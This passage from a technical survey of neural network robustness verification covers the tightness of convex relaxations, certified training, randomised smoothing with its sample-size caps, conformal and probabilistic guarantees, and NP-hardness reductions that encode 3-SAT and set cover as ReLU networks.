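Li and colleagues ranked these methods by tightness, using their own benchmark and published results. A higher rank in the table means tighter bounds. The table also gives the computation needed for a network with k layers of w neurons. The image set is the largest on which researchers had certified a radius of at least 1/255 by the time of the survey. The last two columns give the ℓ∞ results for the small network.

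| Method | Cost | Largest image set | Rank | Margin at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant (ℓ∞ norms) | kw² | Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 2 − 4ε | 0.5 |
| Intervals | kw² | Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 2 − 4ε | 0.5 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | kw³ | Tiny ImageNet | 4 | 2 − 3ε | 0.67 |
| Triangle linear program | polynomial | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2 − 3ε | 0.67 |
| Semidefinite program | polynomial | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 2 − 2.41ε | 0.83 |
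| Multi-neuron constraints | kw³ to 2^(kw) | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 2 − 2ε | 1 |

Zonotope methods, which use parallel upper and lower lines, rank third. The small network follows the general order, but that order is partly empirical and individual networks can depart from it, as the ℓ2 trick shows. On networks with more than about ten layers, errors accumulate so much that linear relaxations certify almost nothing. On the full ImageNet dataset, only randomised smoothing gave useful certificates.

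### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether the gap comes from solving the relaxation imprecisely, in which case more computation could remove it. They first showed that a large family of verifiers, including interval bounds, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, relaxes each layer's activation functions separately. For ReLU networks, no verifier in this family can do better than the triangle relaxation with the tightest limits it can compute for each neuron. Salman and colleagues also proved that the same limit applies to several methods that solve the problem's dual, a related maximisation problem.

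The small network is already at this barrier. The limits of −2ε and 2ε on its neurons' inputs are exact, so more computation cannot raise the triangle's certified radius above 2/3.

Salman and colleagues measured the barrier on trained networks by solving linear programs for the limits of every hidden neuron and then for the final margins. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those of a fast method by Wong and Kolter, a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit, and a gradient attack. The table shows some results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The three verifier columns give the share of test images that each method failed to certify, and the attack column gives the share that the network misclassified before or after the attack.

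| Training | ε | Ordinary test error | Fast method | Best triangle bounds | Mixed-integer solver | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 35.11% | 26.41% | 13.48% | 10.06% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 75.85% | 65.70% | 48.67% | 20.37% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% | 15.86% |
| certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 13.39% |

In the first row, which gives the clearest evidence, the best triangle bounds certified about nine percentage points more images than the fast method, but at least another 13% of the images were robust and remained uncertified. In the second and third rows, the mixed-integer solver often ran out of time, so the true share of non-robust images is uncertain.

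They also compared radii on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack distance. Li and colleagues cite this range as the gap between linear programming and complete verification, but some of the gap may come from attacks that missed the nearest counterexample.

The barrier applies to relaxations that treat each neuron separately and use only its weighted sum. Multi-neuron constraints, semidefinite programs and the relaxation over all of a neuron's inputs are not subject to it. In the experiments in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, a fast algorithm based on this last relaxation outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

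### Which functions can a relaxation bound exactly?

A relaxation may be exact on one network but loose on another that computes the same function with different weights. Choosing a better network for the same function might therefore avoid the barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies when such a network exists. The paper calls an analysis precise if its lower and upper bounds are exact on every box of inputs.

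For functions of one input, whether the bounds can be precise depends on the relaxation. Interval bounds can be precise for any monotone piecewise linear function, but not for |x|. The usual network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and on the interval from −1 to 1, interval bounds give an upper bound of 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation gives (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, which is exact. Baader and colleagues proved that DeepPoly and the triangle can be precise for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, and that multi-neuron relaxations can be precise for the non-convex ones too.

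With two inputs, the triangle fails even on the larger of two numbers, which we can write as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

If x and y lie between 0 and 1, their maximum is at most 1. The triangle allows ReLU(x − y) to reach (x − y + 1)/2, so y + ReLU(x − y) can reach (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1). Baader and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. Near a suitable point on the line x = y, every neuron either changes state along that line or doesn't change state at all. They showed that any such network can be reduced, without making the triangle bounds worse, to the single-ReLU network whose bound is too high.

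This limit applies only to exact bounds, and a verifier can prove robustness with any positive lower bound on the margin. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are accurate to within any chosen error. But the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will find such a network, or that the network will be small.

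Multi-neuron relaxations cannot always give exact bounds either. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, construct a network whose first ReLU layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂, and the true minimum is 1. A convex relaxation that contains two points must also contain the point halfway between them, so it includes (1, 1), where the sum is 0. If the relaxation handles one layer at a time, constraints on later layers cannot remove that point, however many neurons the verifier considers together.

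A relaxation that spans both layers would avoid this error. But the network's designer can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged until the relaxation no longer spans both original layers. Mao and colleagues proved that a relaxation spanning any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% has an arbitrarily large error on some network. They checked all their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

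They also proved that every ReLU network, including those that compute max(x, y), has an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The general construction isn't a practical verification method, because it uses the exact output bounds that a verifier is meant to compute. A joint relaxation of the ReLU layer is already exact for the small network, because the network has only one such layer and its margin is a linear function of that layer's outputs.

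### Using multi-neuron constraints sparingly

Joint constraints are tight but take a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds them for only two or three neurons at a time, all in the same layer. It chooses the neurons with a score adapted from a branching rule. The groups are kept small because the method considers 4 combinations of outputs for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, it computes a bound for every pattern of active and inactive neurons in the group and keeps the weakest bound, so that the constraint holds in all cases.

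They built the method into Marabou and used it only for the first round of bounds. DeepPoly supplied the bounds after each split. They ran 344 robustness queries on small MNIST networks, with a limit of just under four hours each:

| First round of bounds | Queries solved | Average time on solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint constraints on a few neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
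| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

The averages cover different sets of queries, so the counts are the better comparison. Most of the gain came from a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, on which the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries and DeepPoly solved 33. Constraining nearly all the neurons solved none of these queries in time, but on a network that includes multiplication and softmax it solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the partial method and 10 for DeepPoly. The right number of joint constraints therefore depends on the network. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy queries.

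### Training networks to suit the bounds

How loose the bounds are depends on the network as well as the method, so another response is to change the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on the training examples. Certified training runs an incomplete verifier during training and calculates the loss from the verifier's lower bounds on the margins, so this loss is at least as large as the loss at any point in the ball. Reducing it makes the network more robust and the bounds tighter.

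A small change to the hand-worked network shows how this happens. Let the margin be

2 − ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂) − ReLU(ax₁ − bx₂)

with a and b positive or zero. Interval bounds give a margin of at least 2 − 2(a + b)ε, while the true minimum is 2 − 2aε as long as b is no larger than a. Starting from a = b = 1, training can raise the interval bound by reducing b. At b = 0 the bound is exact, and the certified radius has risen from 1/2 to 1 although the true radius has not changed. But the network no longer responds to x₂. At (0, 2.5) the original network answers B and the new one answers A, which is an error if B is correct.

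In Salman and colleagues' results, the fast method failed to certify 18.32% of the images for a network with certified training at ε = 0.1, about four percentage points more than the mixed-integer solver. The difference was 37 points with adversarial training.

Certified training increased the ordinary test error. For the same architecture, the error was 2.05% with ordinary training, while with certified training it was 4.09% at ε = 0.1, 15.72% at ε = 0.2 and 39.22% at ε = 0.3. Certification may not account for all of this increase, because adversarial training at ε = 0.1 also raised the error, to 3.33%. The network was also small, and the training method was an early one. By August 2022, Li and colleagues had listed MNIST networks with a certified accuracy above 93% at ε = 0.3, so these networks misclassified fewer than 7% of the unaltered images.

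Oddly, the loosest relaxation works best for training. Interval bounds usually produce better certified networks than tighter relaxations do, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their being smoother and more continuous as the weights change. Tighter bounds can be harder for the training algorithm to improve. Training with intervals alone reduces accuracy substantially, so recent methods mix in a loss calculated from an attack:

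α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss from an attack)

A smaller α generally improves ordinary accuracy, but the resulting network needs a tighter verifier, usually a complete one. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained for one kind of bound often get poor results when verified with another.

De Palma writes that verifiability still has "a significant cost in standard performance", and that even the best certified networks have a worse balance of accuracy and robustness than adversarially trained ones. The two kinds of robustness are not equivalent, since certified robustness is proved and adversarial robustness is measured only against known attacks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also reports that certified networks generally do far worse on unaltered data, but shows that poor tuning accounts for part of the reported loss. An automatic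 search over training settings produced networks that improved on published results in both ordinary and certified accuracy. The study also found that recent methods had advanced less than their papers suggested, especially at larger radii.

De Palma trains certified networks with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The certified network learns to reproduce both the correct labels and the values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained teacher network. This significantly improved the balance between accuracy and certified robustness on image benchmarks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also trains certified networks by distillation, then checks them with the complete verifier α,β-CROWN.

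### Incomplete verifiers inside complete ones

The choice of relaxation matters for complete verifiers too, because branch and bound uses an incomplete verifier to bound each region. It needs fewer splits when the bounds are tighter and spends less time on each region when they are faster to compute.

With the joint constraint on its two neurons, the small network needs no splits at ε = 0.9 because the first bound is already 0.2, whereas the triangle's upper lines needed three regions. With interval bounds, splitting neurons alone never completes the proof. When both ReLUs are active, the margin is 2 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2, but interval bounds treat the two outputs as independent and give −1.6. No unstable neuron remains to split, so the verifier would need a linear program or smaller input boxes to settle that region.

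Mao and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison. In the worst case, branch and bound with the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more regions than with a single-neuron relaxation, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. The multi-neuron relaxation is not faster on every network, because each bound takes longer to compute. β-CROWN gained its speed by using bounds that are faster to compute and exploring many more branches.

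## Can a certificate hold only with high probability?

Yes. A probabilistic verifier draws random samples, and it may wrongly certify a non-robust input if the probability of this is at most α, a small number the user sets in advance. Li and colleagues require that, on every instance whose ball contains an adversarial example, a probabilistic verifier A satisfies

Pr[A = false] ≥ 1 − α

A deterministic verifier must answer "false" on such an instance every time. A typical α is 0.001.

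The probability comes from the verifier's sampling. The network, the input and the ball are fixed, so the condition must hold even if an attacker chose the input, as long as the attacker cannot predict the samples. If we ran the verifier 1,000 times on one non-robust input, we would expect at most one wrong certificate.

α is not the share of certificates that are wrong. Suppose that only 10 of 10,000 images are robust and α is 0.001. The verifier may wrongly certify about 10 of the others, so up to half of its certificates could be false. The guarantee also fails if someone repeats a run until it succeeds. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of certifying a non-robust input can reach 63%.

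### Randomised smoothing

All the probabilistic verifiers in Li and colleagues' survey rely on randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define it as

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + η) = c]

where η is random noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each coordinate. In other words, g returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of x.

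Suppose f returns class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. If the input moves by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of A can fall. Cohen and colleagues find the limit by asking which f, among all those that return A with probability p at x, does worst at x + δ. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. At x + δ, this worst classifier returns A with probability

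Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is more than half whenever the ℓ2 length of δ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

so g returns A everywhere within that distance of x. The proof uses no fact about f except p, so it works for any architecture. For the same reason the radius cannot be improved without more information, because f might actually have that flat boundary.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their usual settings are:

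1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on the true probability that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be new because a class may have had the highest count in the first batch by chance, and reusing that count would inflate the estimate.

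In the best case, all 100,000 copies get the same class. If the true probability were q, this would happen with probability q¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The lower bound is the q for which that equals 0.001:

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Φ⁻¹(p) is then about 3.81, so the certified radius is about 3.8σ. More noise-free agreement is impossible, so this is the most that 100,000 samples can ever certify. Even if f returned A for every possible input, which would make the true radius of g infinite, the certificate would stop at 3.8σ. The cap rises slowly with the number of samples:

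| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples. Raising σ instead takes fewer samples, but the added noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

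### The certificate is for the smoothed classifier

A smoothing certificate describes the smoothed network g, not the original network f, and the two can differ. In the hand-worked example with σ = 0.5, f returns A for about 97.5% of the noisy copies of (0, 0). Using this exact probability instead of an estimate gives g a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.98, while f's true radius is 1.

If we add the narrow ridge that made the network answer B at (0.25, 0) while passing all 121 grid tests, p falls only to about 96.7% and the certified radius to 0.92, because few noisy copies land on the ridge. The altered network has a counterexample at a distance of 0.25, within the certified radius. The certificate is still correct because the smoothed network answers A at (0.25, 0), but it would be false as a claim about the underlying network.

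The two classifiers can also give different labels without any ridge. At (0.95, 1), the original network outputs A by a margin of 0.05, but most noisy copies of this point fall on the other side of the boundary, so the smoothed network outputs B.

Getting the guarantee therefore requires deploying g, which runs f many times for every prediction. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image and 0.15 seconds to predict its label from 100 noisy copies. They also had to train f on noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include them.

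Predictions made from samples have their own error probability, and the program abstains when the vote is too close. With α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force more abstentions by moving an image to a point inside the certified radius where the two leading classes are nearly tied. The certificate guarantees that g's label is unchanged at that point, but the program may still abstain.

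### Tolerating a small share of errors

Sampling can also test probabilistic robustness, which depends on how likely a random change within the ball is to produce an adversarial example. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the subject, distinguishes this property from worst-case robustness. A verifier of probabilistic robustness can correctly answer "yes" for a ball that contains adversarial examples.

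*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies one such property, which holds if the share of the ball with the wrong label is less than ε. This ε is a share and not a radius, so a clearer symbol is κ, which *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) uses for a similar limit. The hand-worked network is not robust in the square with half-width 1.01, but it satisfies the weakened property there with κ = 0.01, because counterexamples fill only about 0.5% of the square.

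The tolerance κ is part of the property, while α describes the verifier, and a method can have either one without the other:

| Property | Verdict is certain | Verdict is right with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample in the ball | Deterministic verifiers | Randomised smoothing, for g |
| Only a small share of counterexamples | PV, a branch-and-bound verifier | Sampling tests for ε-weakened robustness |

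PV comes from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024).

Huang and colleagues prove that deciding the weakened property exactly is also hard in the worst case, so they test random points from the ball. They set separate limits, both normally 0.001, on the probability of accepting a network that fails the property and the probability of rejecting one that satisfies it by some margin. For a CIFAR-10 network with 558,080 neurons, the test took 3.3 seconds at κ = 0.001. The verifier ERAN took 2,971 seconds on the same network, but it was checking the stronger, worst-case property.

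The published formulas for this test mistakenly use p(1 − p), the variance of a single sample, instead of its square root. With κ = 0.01, they give a sample size of 891, and a network with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass about a third of the time instead of 0.1% of the time. A corrected test needs about 11,000 samples, which is still practical.

Whether the weakened property is enough depends on where the changes come from. Huang and colleagues consider changes such as raindrops on a lens or a shift in the light, for which a failure rate is a sensible measure. They found that for 4.18% of the test images one network misclassified, the network correctly labelled more than 99% of the points in a ball centred on the image. An attacker would look for the points it mislabelled, so a low failure rate gives less assurance against attacks.

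### Complete and probabilistic at once

Li and colleagues remarked in their survey that no verifier was yet both complete and probabilistic, but their definitions allow one. If a complete verifier changed one in a thousand of its "false" answers to "true" at random, it would still certify every robust instance and would meet the probabilistic condition with α = 0.001, but the change would only make it worse.

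The remark still appears to hold for useful verifiers of worst-case robustness. Smoothing is incomplete because its radius is capped and because its formula assumes the worst possible f. In 2026, De Palma still lists smoothing separately from complete and incomplete verifiers, as a source of probabilistic certificates.

*BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch and bound to decide whether a network keeps a required margin with at least a given probability, such as 95%, under Gaussian noise. On two toy networks, its verdicts and PV's all matched the known answers. The paper presents this as a sign that both methods are sound and complete, but agreement on two networks cannot establish either property in general. BaB-prob estimates some of its probabilities when the exact calculation would take too long, and its verdicts then hold only with a certain confidence.

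### Conformal guarantees

Conformal inference uses observed values to set a limit that a new value will probably not exceed. To apply it to a network, a tool draws random inputs from the ball, runs the network on them, and scores each output by how far it is from a reference. It then sorts the scores and takes one of the highest as the limit. If every output within the limit has the required label, the tool reports the network as robust.

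Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the guarantee with two numbers. Coverage is the share of future inputs whose scores stay within a limit set from a random sample, and confidence is the probability that the sample gave a limit with at least that coverage. For example, if the limit is the second-highest score among 1,000 sampled inputs, their formula gives at least 99% coverage with 99.95% confidence.

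The guarantee applies to a new input drawn at random from the same distribution, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. For the hand-worked network at ε = 1.01, a conformal method using 10,000 uniform samples would almost certainly report, with 99% confidence, that at least 99% of the square gets label A. That is true, but the square still contains counterexamples. A conformal method can therefore return "robust" on a non-robust instance nearly every time, which violates Li and colleagues' condition for a probabilistic verifier of worst-case robustness.

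The tool NNV used a conformal method alongside sound methods in the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions. The conformal method scales better to large networks and inputs, but Ladner and colleagues note that it gives "only probabilistic guarantees". The scoring rules have no separate category for probabilistic verdicts, so a correct "robust" earns the same points whether it comes from a proof or from samples.

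*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this mode when exact analysis is infeasible, as with networks that label every pixel of a medical image. Smoothing is difficult to use on such networks because it certifies each pixel separately, and each certificate has its own chance of being false. With 10,000 pixels and α = 0.001 for each, the expected number of false certificates could be as high as 10. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this by scoring the whole output at once.

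### What smoothing costs

The allowed chance of error, α, can be made much smaller with little loss of certified radius. In the best case with 100,000 samples, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy changed little with α.

The choice of norm matters much more. A standard ImageNet image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 extends to an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, smoothing can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 3.8. Li and colleagues cite proofs that this difficulty is unavoidable for any method that uses only the class probabilities. For ℓ1 balls, smoothing works well and doesn't always need random sampling. One method uses discrete noise that allows exact calculation, and on CIFAR-10 it certified 51.33% of images at radius 2, compared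 with 48% for the best sampling-based method in the survey.

The remaining drawback is computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) puts the number of network runs at about 2,000 per image, far fewer than Cohen and colleagues' 100,000, because the radius is small. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.14 requires only a lower bound on p above 0.61. At that radius, smoothing certified 56.08% of ImageNet images with the correct label. A deterministic method that Hu and colleagues published in 2023 certified 35.0% with a single run, on a different architecture. Smoothing still certifies more images, but it is no longer the only method with useful certificates on ImageNet, as it was in Li and colleagues' survey.

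Fewer samples give looser bounds. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to a language model that detects network attacks, with 200 samples per certificate. On one dataset, robustness under attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than certified accuracy. The paper attributes the gap to the small sample. The gap was probably also widened because the attacks were designed against a different model and the robustness figure leaves out inputs that were misclassified before any attack.

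Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee again. Without training a new network, they calibrate a quick test on unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass it even though an attacker has changed their label. The test needs one run of the network, plus 50 to choose the label, and it approved 56.11% of images, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing. Running full smoothing on the images the test rejected raised the share to 72.35%, at an average of 829 runs per image. The 5% limit is an average over all inputs and doesn't guarantee anything about a single one, so the wrong approvals could all fall in the same rare class.

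## Why is exact verification hard?

Exact verification is hard because a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, and proving that network robust means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does.

"Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input, which for a verifier is the written description of the network and the ball. Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by how hard they are to answer or check:

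- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such evidence.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. CoNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would make P equal to NP, which most researchers assume is false.

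In an appendix to their paper on Reluplex, Katz and colleagues state that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching for a counterexample in an ℓ∞ ball is a problem of this kind. A network is locally robust if no counterexample exists, so deciding local robustness is coNP-complete.

Li and colleagues call complete verification NP-complete. This common shorthand obscures a difference between proving that a network is robust and proving that it is not. A counterexample is a short proof that a network is not robust, but nobody knows of an equally short kind of proof that works for every robust network. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

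### Turning a formula into a network

Proofs of such results usually start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three different variables, any of which may be negated. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

To turn a formula into a network, give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. These inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point where every input is 1/2. The network adds up two kinds of cost:

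- Each input x costs x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that, so it is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.
- Each clause has a cost that is positive when the clause is false. For "a or b or not c" it is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). If all inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.

No term in the total is negative inside the ball, so the total is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network uses this total as the score of class A, the required label, and gives class B a constant score of 0. The margin is then positive throughout the ball, and the network is robust, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

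This version relies on counting ties as failures, but giving class B a score of 1/2 instead of 0 removes that dependence. Suppose we round each input of some point to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the resulting assignment makes a clause false. If the three inputs in that clause moved by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the clause contributed at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃ to the total at the original point. The inputs contributed another d₁ + d₂ + d₃, so the total was at least 1. Rounding always makes some clause of an unsatisfiable formula false, so the total for such a formula is at least 1 everywhere in the ball. For a satisfiable formula, the total reaches 0. With the new score for class B, the smallest margin is therefore at least 1/2 if the formula is unsatisfiable and is −1/2 if it is satisfiable.

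The table shows some points for the formula "(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c)", with the score of class B set to 1/2:

| Input (a, b, c) | Cost of inputs | First clause | Second clause | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

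The fourth row is a counterexample, and rounding it gives the satisfying assignment in the fifth.

For k variables and m clauses, the network needs only one hidden layer with k + m + 1 ReLUs, one of which just passes on the sum of the inputs. The construction works for a ball of any radius because we can rescale the inputs. For a radius of 1/255, we multiply the first layer's weights by 127.5 and adjust its biases.

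Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier fails to certify some network whose margin is at least 1/2 across the whole ball. Near-ties do not cause this difficulty, since the smallest margin is never close to zero.

### Repairs to the original proof

Katz and colleagues used nearly the same clause costs, but a different way to force the inputs towards 0 or 1. For a small number δ, they computed ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out that this holds for every x between 0 and 1, so the requirement excludes none of these values. Setting every input to 1/2 would therefore satisfy the original construction for any formula, because three literals of 1/2 add up to more than 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced the requirement with the input cost used above, with its sign reversed.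 Katz and colleagues also repaired this part in a later version.

The other gap was in the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed a counterexample as the short evidence, but they did not show that one exists with coordinates short enough to write down in polynomial space. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of each ReLU as evidence. Once the states are fixed, a linear program can find a suitable input in polynomial time. For the hand-worked network at ε = 1.1, the evidence is that both ReLUs are active, and the linear program finds a point with margin −0.2. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial length, so short counterexamples do exist and the original claim was correct.

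Encoded formulas are also useful for testing verifiers. The right answer for a trained network is usually unknown, but a satisfiability solver can independently check whether an encoded formula is satisfiable, which gives the right answer for the corresponding network. The 2026 verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues included a benchmark named sat_relu, whose name suggests this kind of encoding.

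### Approximating the radius

Even approximating the robustness radius is hard for the ℓ1 norm. If r* is the exact radius and r is the radius a verifier certifies, the approximation ratio is r*/r, which is 1 for an exact answer and larger for a looser one. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for ReLU networks with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. If P ≠ NP, this rules out a polynomial-time verifier that always certifies at least half of the exact radius.

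The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given list so that together they contain every element. The network has one input per set, and the centre of the ball is the point where all inputs are 0. Raising an input close to 1 selects that set and adds about 1 to the ℓ1 distance. The network's output is positive only if the selected sets cover every element, so the nearest counterexample corresponds to the smallest cover. With d sets in the list, an input counts as selected once it exceeds 1 − 1/d. If the smallest cover has t sets, then

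r* = t(1 − 1/d)

For example, suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3, and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}. The smallest cover has two sets, so r* = 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. A good approximation of r* would give a good approximation of the smallest cover, and earlier work had shown that finding such an approximation is NP-hard.

In the theorem's statement, n is the number of neurons, but in its proof n is the number of elements to cover, which is smaller. The proof still gives a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, though the constant factor may be smaller.

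Weng and colleagues also prove a result about running time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n. If the hypothesis is true, then for some fixed c between 0 and 1, no algorithm that takes 2^o(n^c) steps can achieve the ratio in the theorem. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP and was still unproven on 3 September 2026, the date of the current version of Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, which relies on it throughout.

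The hypothesis also implies that exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case. It applies even to formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to their number of variables, and the networks that encode these formulas have a proportional number of ReLUs. An exact verifier that took only 2^o(n) steps on networks with n ReLUs would therefore refute the hypothesis. A better algorithm than trying all 2ⁿ cases might still reduce the exponent by a constant factor.

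### Other norms

Li and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a constant fraction of the true radius, without mentioning that the theorem covers only ℓ1. Weng and colleagues did not prove this broader claim, but it is true and has a short proof based on a construction in Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*.

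The construction starts with a graph whose edges have whole-number weights, some of them negative. It is NP-complete to decide whether we can divide the vertices into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to more than zero. Give each vertex i an input xᵢ, and let

φ(x) = the sum of wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges

A ReLU network can compute this because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). If we set the inputs in one group to 1 and the others to 0, φ equals the total weight between the groups.

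If no division has a positive total, φ is never positive. As a threshold slides from the smallest coordinate of an input x to the largest, it divides the vertices into those below it and those above it. The length |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the distance over which the threshold separates i from j, so φ(x) adds up the totals of these divisions, each weighted by the distance over which it holds, and none of these totals is positive.

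Now build a network with three classes, and choose a large number M. Class A, the required label, has a score of 1. Class B has the score φ(x), and class C has the score x₁ + 1 − M. The margin is the smaller of 1 − φ(x) and M − x₁, so it is 1 at the origin. There are two cases:

- If no division has a positive total, only class C can defeat A. It ties with A at x₁ = M, so r* = M in all three norms.
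- If some division has a positive total, that total is at least 1. The matching input of zeros and ones is then a counterexample at an ℓ∞ distance of 1. Its ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances are at most the number of vertices.

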